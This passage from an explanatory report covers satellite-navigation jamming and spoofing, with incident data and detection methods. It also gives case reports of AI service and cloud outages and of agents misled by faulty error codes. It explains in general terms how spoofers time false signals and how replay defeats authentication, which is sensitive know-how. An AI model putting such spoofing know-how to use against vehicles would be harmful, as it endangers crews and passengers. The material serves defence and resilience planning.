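measured distance = true distance + speed of light × error of the receiver's clock

A receiver must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from four satellites. If its clock is one microsecond fast, every measured distance is 300 metres too long, and the receiver can calculate and remove this error. If only one satellite's signal is a microsecond late, the delay shifts the calculated position instead. A spoofer times its false signals so that they all match the same wrong position.

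The same calculation gives the receiver the exact time. GPS also sets ships' clocks and supports their radar, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*, so interference can disrupt equipment that a crew might use as a backup.

### Who controls the signals

The US Space Force operates GPS. GLONASS and BeiDou also serve their countries' armed forces, while Galileo is under civilian control.

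The United States used to degrade civilian GPS on purpose. Under a policy called *Selective Availability*, which began in 1990, GPS satellites broadcast slightly wrong timing, so civilian positions could be off by about 100 metres. Military receivers had secret keys that removed the error. The government switched Selective Availability off during the Gulf War of 1990–91 because the army was short of military receivers and many soldiers carried civilian ones.

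Civilian users found a way around Selective Availability, the deliberate blurring of civilian GPS signals. A station at a known location can measure the error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard built a network of such stations, so one part of the government was correcting errors that another part had introduced. President Clinton ended Selective Availability in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved about tenfold. By then the United States could instead deny GPS signals in a chosen region. In 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the blurring feature.

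A state can jam another state's satellite navigation system in one region using only transmitters, without any satellites of its own. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, wrote in its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) that military forces are the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation.

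A receiver that uses all four systems is well protected if one government withdraws its service, but less well protected against jamming, because they broadcast in neighbouring or shared frequency bands and one strong transmitter can block them all at once. This is a common-cause failure, so IATA advises airlines to check how well such receivers cope with interference across the whole range before paying for them.

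### Jamming is easier to notice than spoofing

A GPS signal reaches the ground with a power of about a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt, so even a small jammer can overpower it. IATA says crews usually notice jamming at once because their systems stop receiving the signal. Spoofing produces a false position that looks normal, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit, and IATA considers it the greater risk. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, recommends that official notices to pilots call GNSS "unreliable" where there is jamming and "misleading" where there is spoofing, according to *Global Developments related to GNSS RFI* (Alnadaf, 2026).

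A false position can spread to other equipment. Aircraft carry a system that compares their position with a map of the terrain and warns the crew to pull up if the ground is too close. *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025), presented to an ICAO regional meeting, reports 15,023 such warnings in IATA's flight data between January 2023 and September 2024, all during cruise, when aircraft are normally far above the ground. A crew that has heard many false warnings may be slower to react to a real one.

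Navigation problems can also continue after the interference ends. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

### Ways to detect interference

Signal strength is the simplest thing to check. Jamming makes the satellite signals weaker relative to the background noise, and false signals are often stronger than real ones. Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys (2026), in *Chasing Lightning*, used this to find a source of interference in space. For each reading at a ground station, they compared the strength with readings a few seconds earlier and later:

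drop = (strength before + strength after) / 2 − strength now

If successive readings are 45, 39 and 45 decibels, the signal has dropped by 6 decibels, to a quarter of its usual strength relative to the noise. On June 9, 2021, 58 stations as far apart as Finland, Italy and Greenland detected a drop at the same moment. No transmitter on the ground or in an aircraft could have reached them all. Clements and colleagues traced the bursts to Russian early warning satellites and found 75 days with a strong burst between January 2019 and early May 2026. The bursts lasted less than ten seconds and mostly fell in working hours on weekdays, which suggests that people were triggering them. Checking for such drops can miss a spoofer who matches the strength of the real signals.

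A receiver can also check whether the satellite signals are consistent with each other. If it receives signals from five or more satellites, it can recalculate its position leaving out one satellite at a time and see whether the result changes. This exposes a single faulty satellite, but it does not detect a spoofer who imitates all of them consistently.

A receiver with several antennas is much harder to spoof because it can work out a signal's direction from tiny differences in how the signal arrives at each antenna. Real signals come from all over the sky, while those from a single spoofer come from one direction. The extra antennas need space, which is limited on a small drone.

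Authentication lets the receiver check who produced the data in a signal. Galileo has offered a free authentication service, OSNMA, since July 2025. The satellites broadcast their navigation data with a short code that depends on a secret key, and about half a minute later they release the key so that the receiver can check the code. A forger can't produce a valid code for invented data because the key is still secret when the code has to be sent.

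OSNMA authenticates the navigation data but not the signal's travel time, so an attacker can record real signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, and their authentication codes will still be valid. OSNMA also does nothing against jamming. Aviation will take years to benefit, since ICAO's plan, as Alnadaf presents it, is for aircraft to have onboard interference detection in 2027–2029 and authenticated signals from 2030.

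A system can compare its satellite position with information about its own movement. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, applied this check from outside the ships, using the positions they broadcast over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). They marked a position as implausible if the ship was on land, moved faster than 60 knots, or was more than five kilometres from where its earlier course and speed would have taken it.

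A road vehicle can use tighter limits because it has more sensors. The method in *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) sets its alarm threshold at the largest difference it has observed between GPS and the vehicle's own sensors, to allow for their normal errors. Spoofing that shifts the position slowly can still stay below such a limit.

### How long a vehicle can manage without satellites

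An *inertial* system measures acceleration and rotation, and adds up the measurements to estimate how far the vehicle has moved. It needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it. But small errors add up too. A constant error in the measured acceleration becomes a growing error in speed and an even faster-growing error in position:

drift = ½ × acceleration error × time²

Suppose the sensor in the courier's van is wrong by 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity. Tilting the sensor by 0.06 degrees would cause this error. After one minute the position estimate is off by ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres, and after ten minutes by ½ × 0.01 × 600² = 1,800 metres.

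*Wheel sensors* measure distance directly, so their error grows with the distance driven instead of with the square of the time. The table assumes that they are wrong by 1% and that the van drives at 50 kilometres an hour:

| Time without satellites | Inertial drift | Wheel sensor error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5 m | 1.4 m |
| 1 minute | 18 m | 8 m |
| 10 minutes | 1,800 m | 83 m |

The inertial system is better for the first few seconds and much worse later. Wheel sensors also let the van correct the inertial system. When the van waits at a traffic light, its speed is zero, so any speed the inertial system still shows must be an error. But wheels slip on ice, and they don't measure direction well. A one-degree error in the van's estimated heading will put its estimated position about 145 metres to one side of the true position after ten minutes.

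Cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can stop the error from growing. If the van recognises a building whose location it has stored, it can reset its position. Even a plain road map helps, because the van must be on a road, and a right turn shows which junction it has reached. These methods fail where there is nothing to recognise, such as in thick fog or on the open sea. They also need a map stored on board, because a van that fetches its map online still depends on an outside service.

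Airliners carry much better inertial systems, which typically drift about two kilometres an hour. In KVIA's *Military GPS jamming linked to deadly plane crash in Capitan Mountains area* (2026), a retired Air Force pilot said that pilots commonly see warnings of GPS trouble and then rely on this backup.

An inertial backup may still depend on the satellite signals it is meant to replace. Many systems continuously use satellite positions to correct inertial drift. If spoofing goes unnoticed, the software will adjust a good inertial estimate towards the false position, and both will be wrong by the time someone notices. A safer design also keeps a second estimate that never uses satellite data.

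### How much interference there is

IATA collects data that its members' aircraft record automatically. According to provisional figures in its assessment, these aircraft lost GPS 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 times in 2023, 56.1 times in 2024 and 57.1 times in 2025. These figures count lost signals, and a spoofed receiver still has a signal, so spoofing could have grown in 2025 without raising the rate. IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing for this data set. According to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*, jamming rose by 67% and spoofing by 193% between 2023 and 2025 in IATA's separate collection of incident reports.

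Reports, however, miss most events. The figures that Faqir presented to ICAO, for January 2023 to September 2024, include both kinds of data:

| | Events | Per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Signal losses in recorded flight data | 998,073 | 79.85 |
| Reported interference | 36,253 | 0.77 |
| of which jamming | 25,756 | 0.54 |
| of which spoofing | 10,497 | 0.21 |

The recorded rate is about a hundred times the reported one. Some of the recorded losses were probably too brief to be worth reporting, and the two data sets cover different flights. The rate of 79.85 is well above the yearly rates in IATA's later assessment, so IATA seems to have changed how it counts events or flights. Trends within one data set are more reliable than any single rate.

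Interference is heavily concentrated near conflicts. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* reports that Sweden and five neighbouring countries told ICAO that interference had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights over Poland, the Baltic states, Finland and Sweden between January and April 2025, and that more than 27% of flights were affected in April. They traced the interference to places in Russia such as Kaliningrad and St Petersburg.

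In summer 2025, a ship measuring signals in the Baltic Sea had satellite navigation only 83.5% of the time in the worst weeks, GPS World reports. It also recorded more than four days of spoofing in that period. If the courier's other three services each worked 99% of the time, an agent there would have had all four only about 81% of the time.

Estimates of how many ships were affected by satellite navigation interference in 2025 vary with the method. GPSPATRON's *Maritime GNSS Interference Worldwide* counted more than 10,000 in the second quarter, eight times as many as in the first. The European Space Agency's *No signal left behind* (2026) repeats this figure. GPSPATRON, which sells detection equipment, compiled its total from public reports and warns that the growth partly reflects more attention to the problem. The maritime data company Windward gives a figure of more than 13,000 ships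 for the same quarter, but this is not independent confirmation because GPSPATRON's sources included Windward's data.

Raymaker and colleagues give a lower but better documented figure. In AIS data on more than 367,000 ships from late November 2024 to early February 2025, they found 17,936 episodes of implausible movement on 2,663 ships. An episode counted only if at least 70% of the positions in a 30-minute window were implausible, so the method misses short or subtle spoofing. The episodes formed 31 hotspots, with strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22. Half of the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less.

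The UK's Royal Institute of Navigation surveyed more than 300 captains and 100 experts, according to GPS World's *RIN report*. In the Persian Gulf, one of the worst-affected areas, respondents said that interference affected their ships for many hours or more than a day in over half of cases, according to Shipping Telegraph.

The interference continued through late 2026. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that in November it was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day near the Strait of Hormuz, and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. On November 9 it disrupted aviation in the Netherlands. *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026), published by RNTF, an American foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, identifies a Russian ship as the probable source. Interference rates in Latin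 America and the Caribbean have risen above the world average since September 2025, which IATA and ALTA, the regional airline association, link to military operations.

### What happened to human crews

Late on January 29, 2026, seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach, California, reported GPS failures by radio. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, write that the disruption lasted about an hour and affected an area more than 100 miles across. One container ship's broadcasts showed it moving at over 100 knots, and another vessel stopped broadcasting its position for almost an hour. The weather was clear, and all the ships reached port safely. The Coast Guard identified a GPS test as the likely cause. The government publishes a schedule of such tests, but Haley and Goward think many sailors may not have known about this one.

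The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after spoofing displaced its reported position, and it stayed there for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues found the same pattern of false tracks at the same place in data from January 2025. If anyone had been analysing the data at the time, they could have warned ships months before the accident.

On May 14, 2026, an air ambulance crashed into mountains in New Mexico, killing the two pilots and two nurses on board. Before the crash, the pilots told a controller that they had lost GPS, and a supervisor asked the military to stop jamming, Stars and Stripes (2026) reports from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings. Pilots had received notice of the jamming, according to Newsday (2026). The findings don't establish the cause of the crash. The US Department of the Interior's safety notice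 *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) describes the jamming as a possible contributor to the crew's loss of navigation.

Some of the jamming in that area was a safety measure. The army tests spoofing at the nearby White Sands Missile Range, and it placed jammers around the edge so that the false signals would not mislead civilian aircraft, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026). The jamming replaced a failure that gives no warning with one that does. That is usually an improvement, but only if the crew has another way to navigate.

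More such conflicts are likely because jamming is also a defence against drones. In November 2026 the head of the GPS Innovation Alliance, an industry group, warned that US military tests were endangering civilians, according to RNTF's *GPS Innovation Alliance on US Government Jamming & Spoofing* (2026). The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory suggests that states in the Gulf may be interfering with signals along their own coasts to divert Iranian-designed Shahed drones, disrupting navigation for their own ships, aircraft and delivery drivers.

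### What happened to automated systems

Ordinary autopilots act on a false position as if it were correct, as two tests on vehicles without AI showed. In 2012 a team from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed a small helicopter drone at White Sands. The false signals made the drone appear to rise, so its autopilot sent it down, and a safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. A year later the same team used spoofing to steer a yacht off course in the Mediterranean without setting off an alarm on the bridge.

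False positions at sea can also affect software on land. Windward reported that spoofing affected more than 3,000 ships between June 13 and 24, 2025, and that 97% of them appeared to jump onto land. This created false port calls in Iran and set off alerts in several ship-screening systems. Checking for positions on land would have caught nearly all of these cases, but only 3% of the episodes that Raymaker and colleagues found involved such positions. A program that handles ship or van positions therefore needs to check speed and course as well.

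The public evidence on vehicles steered by AI comes almost entirely from tests. In 2019 the security company Regulus Cyber sent false satellite signals to a Tesla Model 3 that was driving itself along a highway, with a person in the driver's seat. The car slowed sharply and turned off the road in the wrong place, as if its exit, still miles away, were just ahead. The test covered one car running now-old software, and Regulus sells protection against spoofing.

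More recent research mostly tests detection. For *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026), researchers drove a car around Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and recorded its camera images, movements and satellite positions. They added spoofing to the recordings afterwards, imitating attacks that would make a car take a wrong turn, miss a turn or misjudge a stop. An AI model then compared the manoeuvre visible in the camera and sensor data with the one the satellite positions implied. This can show whether a model detects spoofing, but not how a car would respond to it.

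Modern self-driving cars should be harder to mislead than the 2012 drone because they combine satellite positions with inertial sensors, lidar and cameras. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on the sensors of self-driving vehicles, concludes that this combination reduces the effect of spoofing. It also reports that some vehicles use satellite data to correct their lidar images for the car's own movement, so spoofing can indirectly make them misjudge the objects around them. Designers should check whether lidar depends on GNSS in this way before counting it as an independent backup.

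An AI system would face the same interference as the human crews. It can compare all its sensors many times a second without getting tired. But it may lack other options a crew has, such as asking a controller for directions or noticing that the coast looks unfamiliar.

### Continue, slow down, return or stop

A vehicle that has lost its satellite position can respond in four main ways:

| Response | Where it suits | Main danger |
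|---|---|---|
| Continue on other sensors | A ship with radar near a coast, or a car in streets that it recognises | The backup drifts, or spoofing has already corrupted it. |
| Slow down | A car or ship that can still detect obstacles | The trip takes longer, so inertial drift grows. |
| Return | A drone close to home | The way back may lead through more interference. |
| Stop | A van near a lay-by | A ship may block a traffic lane, and a drone must land first. |

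The drift formula helps to choose between them. Suppose a self-driving car has a metre to spare on each side within its lane. If it relies only on the inertial sensor from the earlier example, its position error reaches one metre after 14 seconds. That is enough time to brake to a safe stop, but far too little to finish a delivery. If its cameras can detect the lane markings, the car can stay in its lane without the inertial estimate, slow down and drive to a better stopping place.

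Whether a drone should fly home after losing reliable satellite navigation depends on how far away it is. At 15 metres a second, a drone 500 metres from home takes 33 seconds to return and drifts by about six metres, while one ten kilometres away takes 11 minutes and drifts by more than two kilometres. Unless the distant drone can recognise landmarks, it should land at the nearest place that looks clear on its camera.

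Large ships need a long distance to stop, so slowing down and posting lookouts is often safer than stopping in a busy channel. Aircraft have to keep flying, and IATA tells crews to check their position against radio beacons, inertial systems and what they can see, ask controllers for radar directions, and land using procedures that don't need satellites.

With spoofing, the vehicle also has to stop using a signal that still looks good. If the satellite position and the other sensors disagree, software that averages them will place the vehicle between its true position and the false one. The software should instead set the satellite position aside until it has found the reason for the disagreement. When the interference seems to be over, it should check that the satellite position agrees with the wheel sensors and map over several streets before using it again, because a spoofer can also produce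 a strong, steady signal.

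## Case reports of outages

A backup AI model, like a vehicle's backup sensor for when the satellite signal fails, helps only if it keeps working when the main system fails. On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed in the United States.

### Three AI services in one morning

The table gives the times in UTC, seven hours ahead of California. The times come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, from WIRED and from two Pulsetic records of the companies' status posts, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Codex is OpenAI's coding tool.

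| | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble began | 13:23 | 13:30 | 14:43 |
| Fix in place | 16:06 | not disclosed | 15:17 or 15:50 |
| Trouble over | 16:16 | 17:05 | 16:55 |

An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that a fix was in place by about 15:17, but the company announced one on its status page at 15:50. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that the page later recorded a second period of errors.

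The length of the overlap depends on when ChatGPT's disruption ended. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services were disrupted at the same time for 93 minutes, from 14:43 until Claude recovered at 16:16. However, OpenAI says it had fixed the routing error by 15:17. If ChatGPT's disruption ended then, the overlap was 34 minutes.

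Some dependent products also failed. 9to5Google's *It’s not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down* reports that Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, confirmed an outage and attributed it to Grok and Claude. The courier's agent might have done better if it normally used Claude and had an OpenAI model as its backup. The backup would have had 80 minutes of normal service before OpenAI's trouble began, and it might have kept working after that, because OpenAI's status posts named ChatGPT and Codex but not the API that the agent would use.

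### Shared equipment, diverted demand or coincidence

The three companies disclosed different amounts of information. OpenAI told WIRED that a routing error had made its products unavailable for some users. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". SpaceXAI did not name the partners or explain what had failed. Anthropic referred to an "infrastructure issue" without naming a supplier.

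A failure at one of the large clouds probably did not cause the outages. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were running normally.

Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, is a better candidate, at least for Claude and Grok. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of its computing capacity. The two services began to fail seven minutes apart. But The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* reports that Google also rents computing from SpaceX, so the apology to partners doesn't prove that Anthropic was affected. Claude recovered 49 minutes before Grok, perhaps because Anthropic moved work away from Memphis or repaired an unrelated fault.

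In *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*, Anthropic traced a disruption on October 3, 2025 to an error at an upstream provider, which it did not name. Because Anthropic acknowledged a supplier's part in that outage, its vaguer wording in 2026 is slight evidence against a supplier fault, though a company may have commercial reasons to say little about its suppliers.

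A rough calculation suggests that the two outages were unlikely to start so close together by chance. In the incident data that Wu collected for *AIDA*, Anthropic had a disruption of an hour or more every 2.2 days (3,168 minutes) on average. If these started at random, the chance of one starting within seven minutes before or after a given Grok outage would be 14 in 3,168, or about 0.4%. Disruptions cluster in working hours, so the true chance may be several times higher. Even so, a connection between Claude's outage and the Memphis outage seems more likely than not.

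OpenAI's outage is much easier to explain by chance. OpenAI had a disruption of that length every 3.8 days, so by the same reasoning, the chance of one starting during Grok's 215-minute outage is about 4%. With several providers and many outages a year, such overlaps should happen occasionally.

Routing errors also occur without a competitor's outage. In another incident, a change in OpenAI's own routing sent far too much traffic to a small part of its capacity, and people could not load ChatGPT on the web for about 40 minutes. Anthropic had a similar accident on December 14, 2025, when for 78 minutes a wrong network setting discarded requests before they reached the company's models, according to its *Elevated errors across many models* (2025).

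Some users on X proposed a third explanation, that people locked out of Claude and Grok had overwhelmed ChatGPT. Diverted demand can disrupt a service. When ChatGPT and Claude both failed in June 2024, the AI search service Perplexity also went down and attributed its outage to a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). On September 3, however, OpenAI reported that its fix worked at 15:17, while Grok and some Claude models were still failing. Correcting a route would probably not have been enough if extra demand had been the only cause. Demand could still have exposed the routing error or contributed to the second period of trouble.

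The public record therefore doesn't establish that the three outages had a common cause, that events in Memphis caused Claude's outage, or that users displaced from other services disrupted ChatGPT. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google's service history showed no incident, so there is no confirmed fourth outage.

The cause of the Memphis outage is also unknown. A month earlier, Malik (2026) had reported in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* that rapid swings in power demand were wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems at AI data centres. Malik described a general risk, which is not evidence about this outage.

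### A network failure in two waves

OpenAI (2026) disclosed more about an outage six weeks earlier, on July 23, which it traced to a company that runs part of its network infrastructure. The company had planned routine maintenance, but its maintenance system mistakenly extended the work to more devices, including some that carried traffic in and out of whole regions. The system then removed routes that were still in use.

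From 14:44 UTC, requests between OpenAI's services and the systems they depended on failed or timed out. ChatGPT, the API, Codex and features that handle files all had errors. According to BTW Media, OpenAI opened its public incident notice at 15:36, which was 52 minutes after the failures began. At 15:49 engineers started moving traffic away from the affected region.

The supplier reversed the maintenance, and service began to recover at 18:16. Then the supplier's automatic protection against *distributed denial-of-service* (DDoS) attacks, in which many computers flood a service with requests, started to discard legitimate traffic in other regions. OpenAI's report doesn't explain why, but the recovery may have triggered it, because clients that all reconnect and retry at once can look like an attack. Engineers had to get the protection lifted for critical systems and the network limits raised.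 Everything was working again at 21:26, more than three hours after service began to recover.

Attack protection had also disrupted ChatGPT earlier, in September 2025, when misconfigured rules stopped parts of its web page from loading. OpenAI estimates that up to 20% of page loads during the affected period showed no responses.

The second wave on July 23 shows why a customer shouldn't return to a recovered service too quickly. A circuit breaker that closes after one successful trial call could have sent all the courier's work back to OpenAI just before the service failed again. A more cautious harness would send back a tenth of the requests at first and keep the backup model running until the main one had worked steadily for an hour. This costs little if the courier already pays for both models.

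In response to this sequence of events, OpenAI is spreading important services over more regions, making it easier to move traffic automatically, and rehearsing the loss of a region. It is also asking the supplier for clearer alerts and more precise protection against attacks.

### Error messages that give the wrong cause

An error at least gives an agent a reason to look for another way to do its task, but the error can point to the wrong problem, as it did at OpenAI on the evening of June 2, 2026 in California.

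According to OpenAI's incident report (2026), a new configuration made one internal service keep opening connections to a system that other services shared, which used up capacity. As a result, requests to OpenAI's API became slow, people had trouble logging in to ChatGPT, and Codex rejected requests with the code 429.

At about 04:46 UTC on June 3, OpenAI's Codex began rejecting requests from customers who had not exceeded their limits. It returned code 429 ("too many requests") because the separate system it relies on to enforce those limits had failed. OpenAI stopped the rejections at about 05:35 with a temporary measure, but the other services did not recover until 07:01.

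Suppose the courier's agent receives such a 429 while a backup model is available. It may wait, as is recommended for that code. If the courier's limit resets every hour, the agent could be idle for an hour, longer than the fault lasted. It might also ask the dispatcher to buy a higher limit, which would cost money without helping.

The harness can check the message against its own records. If the limit is 500 requests a minute and the harness has sent 12, the code is suspect, and the harness should treat the failure as an outage and switch to the approved backup. This check works only if the harness counts everything that uses the account, because some limits apply to the amount of text instead of the number of requests, and another of the courier's programs may have used up the allowance. Switching to a backup the dispatcher has already approved is safe in either case, because it doesn't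 bypass the first provider's limit.

On April 23, 2026, a fault in Codex gave some users "not found" errors when they started or updated requests, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors in Codex* (2026). The fault lasted only about two hours, but an agent that received this error could conclude that the model no longer existed and remove it from its list.

An outage may be most misleading when it produces no error message. *H1 2026 Cloud and SaaS Reliability Report* (Barua, 2026) describes a repair at GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. The repair was meant for one project, but it ran without its safety settings and deleted about 1.8 billion records from the search index, roughly half the total. For two and a half days, searches left out *pull requests* (proposed changes to code). The pull requests still existed, and people could open and approve them. A coding agent that searched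 for an existing fix could have found nothing and written the same fix again.

| What the agent sees | What it normally means | What had happened | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Too many requests" | The customer is over its limit. | The system that enforces limits had failed. | Wait, or buy a higher limit. |
| "Not found" | The item doesn't exist. | The service had a temporary fault. | Give up on the item or replace it. |
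| A normal page of search results | These are all the matches. | Half the index was missing. | Treat missing items as nonexistent. |

In experiments by Tian and colleagues, a brief, correct description of a fault helped agents far more than extra time did. A wrong description can presumably do comparable harm, since agents act on it. Providers can reduce this risk by returning a separate error code when a limit check itself breaks. They can also decide in advance whether a broken check should *fail open*, letting requests through, or *fail closed*, refusing them. Failing open keeps customers working but removes the protection against overload. Failing closed is better for a check on who may read a customer's file.

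### When a cloud loses its address book

The AWS outage of October 20, 2025 began with a small fault in updating the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. According to Amazon, two automatic programs in northern Virginia updated these addresses. One ran late and installed an outdated list, which the other then deleted because it was old. At 06:48 UTC the database was still running, but its address record was empty, so programs could no longer find it.

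The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers restored it by hand. DynamoDB was reachable again at about 09:25. By then the system that starts new rented servers had lost track of many of the physical machines it manages, because it kept that information in DynamoDB. It tried to reconnect to all of them at once, and its attempts timed out. Engineers had to limit the incoming work and restart parts of the system. Faulty health checks also took working equipment out of service. AWS was back to normal at about 21:20, about 12 hours after engineers repaired the original fault.

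The outage affected thousands of companies, including Perplexity, whose chief executive publicly attributed its service failure to AWS. A second AI model in the same region would not have helped a company that could not reach its own customer accounts and stored data.

Spreading work over several clouds doesn't always prevent an outage. On May 19, 2026, an automated system at Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts software for other businesses. Barua reports that some of Railway's customers ran their programs on AWS or on Railway's own machines, and those programs kept running. But the system that routed incoming traffic ran on Google Cloud. Stored copies of the routes kept traffic moving for a short time, but when they expired, nobody could reach those programs either.

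Google restored Railway's account soon after Railway contacted its account manager, but the outage lasted about eight hours because Railway had to bring its systems back one by one while delayed work piled up. Railway took responsibility for a design that let one supplier's action stop its entire platform. A customer who checked only where its own program ran would have missed Railway's dependence on Google.

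Failover can also fail. On April 24, 2026, a fault in one part of Microsoft's cloud in the eastern United States triggered an automatic failover that never finished. A manual attempt also failed, and problems followed in other parts of the region. The incident lasted more than twelve hours.

### Drone strikes on data centres

In early March 2026, drones struck AWS data centres in the Middle East during the armed conflict there. AWS reported physical damage in its United Arab Emirates and Bahrain regions. Repairing a damaged building takes longer than correcting an address record, which engineers can do within hours.

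A cloud region normally consists of several data centres with separate power supplies, which protects customers against a fire or a power cut at one site. Using two nearby regions protects them against more kinds of failure, but the same war affected both. Customers who had used one region as a backup for the other were exposed to a common-cause failure that a check for shared equipment would not have revealed.

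Barua's report says that Salesforce, which stores business customers' data, took about three weeks and five days to move data from the region to Sweden. Some Salesforce and Slack customers have *data residency* requirements, which oblige them to keep data in a particular country or region. Such rules can leave a company with no permitted backup site outside the danger zone, and someone has to settle whether the data can legally be moved before the transfer begins.

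Salesforce's move took 26 days, close to the 30 that the parcel company in the earlier example needed to change providers. At $2 million a day, 26 days without service would cost the parcel company $52 million. But some Salesforce customers may have kept working for part of the move. Salesforce also has far more data and engineers than most companies, so its time can't be used to forecast theirs.

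By mid-2026 AWS still described its Bahrain region as unavailable and its UAE region as unable to support customers reliably. It expected repairs to take several months and suspended billing in both regions. It advised customers to move whatever they could still reach and restore the rest from remote backups, but customers who had kept all their backups in the same region might have been unable to do so.

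The courier could prepare for such an event at modest cost by storing a daily copy of its orders and customer list in another part of the world, if the law allows it. It should also keep the instructions for rebuilding its system there, because the data is of limited use if the only description of how to run the agent was on the lost servers.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

A vehicle that stops to wait for a failed service takes up part of the road. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 homes and businesses. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets, some at junctions. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

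Waymo explained a few days later that its cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut, but sometimes a car sent a request for a person at a remote centre to confirm its decision. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for a reply while traffic built up around them.

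An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose five people answer requests, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Together they can handle ten requests a minute. On a normal day three arrive each minute, and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises the number to 14, the backlog grows by four a minute:

backlog after 30 minutes = (14 − 10) × 30 = 120 cars

The next car to send a request will wait 120 / 10 = 12 minutes. The size of the fleet limits the backlog, because a waiting car doesn't send more requests. But waiting cars slow the traffic around them, which makes it harder for the others to clear junctions and for staff to reach a stranded vehicle.

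Stopping for a few seconds to request help is a sensible precaution for a self-driving car, but a car that stays stopped in a junction for several minutes becomes a hazard. Drivers steer around it into lanes where others don't expect them, and it may block a fire engine. If the car was about to make a safe turn, waiting was more dangerous than turning would have been.

The cars depended on the confirmation service, and its load rose because another service, the power supply, had failed. Adding staff helps, but few companies will employ enough people for a peak that comes once in ten years. Waymo responded by sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. This reduces requests, but it also means that humans check less in conditions that are unusual for the cars as well.

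Designers can also limit how long a car waits for an answer. After 20 seconds, for instance, it could cross under the four-way rule if its sensors show a clear path, or move to the kerb if it hasn't yet entered the junction. The centre could answer cars that block a junction before those waiting at the roadside. A test with a single car wouldn't show the value of either measure, because the delay appears only when many cars send requests at the same time.

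### Outages that leave no report

Case reports overrepresent backups that didn't work. Cursor appears in reports of the September 3 outage because it failed. A company that switched to another model within seconds had little reason to publish anything, and its customers may never have noticed the outage.

Providers' reports have the same gap. OpenAI's accounts of June 2 and July 23 describe the faults in its own systems in useful detail, but they don't include how many of its customers' agents waited after a false 429, switched providers or invented a result. Only the customers' own logs could show that, and companies seldom publish logs of their mistakes.

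Status pages can also be incomplete. Barua followed 1,082 providers for six months, and 15.9% of them posted no outages. Some of these were probably very reliable, but others may have had outages they didn't post. Barua's report attributes an outage to a supplier only if the provider confirmed it, so it misses cases like Claude's outage on September 3, if Memphis was the cause.

Aviation partly addresses underreporting by letting pilots report near misses in confidence, including those in which a backup worked and nobody was hurt. Operators of AI agents could similarly record every switch to a backup, the reason for it, how long it took and whether the work was correct afterwards. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow to see whether employees can finish the same task with the backup. This test would produce such records without an outage.

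## Case reports of deliberate withdrawal

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models for everyone after the US government ordered it to deny foreigners access to them. Many companies had to try out their backup models unexpectedly.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the version for the general public, has safeguards that block most requests to do this. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

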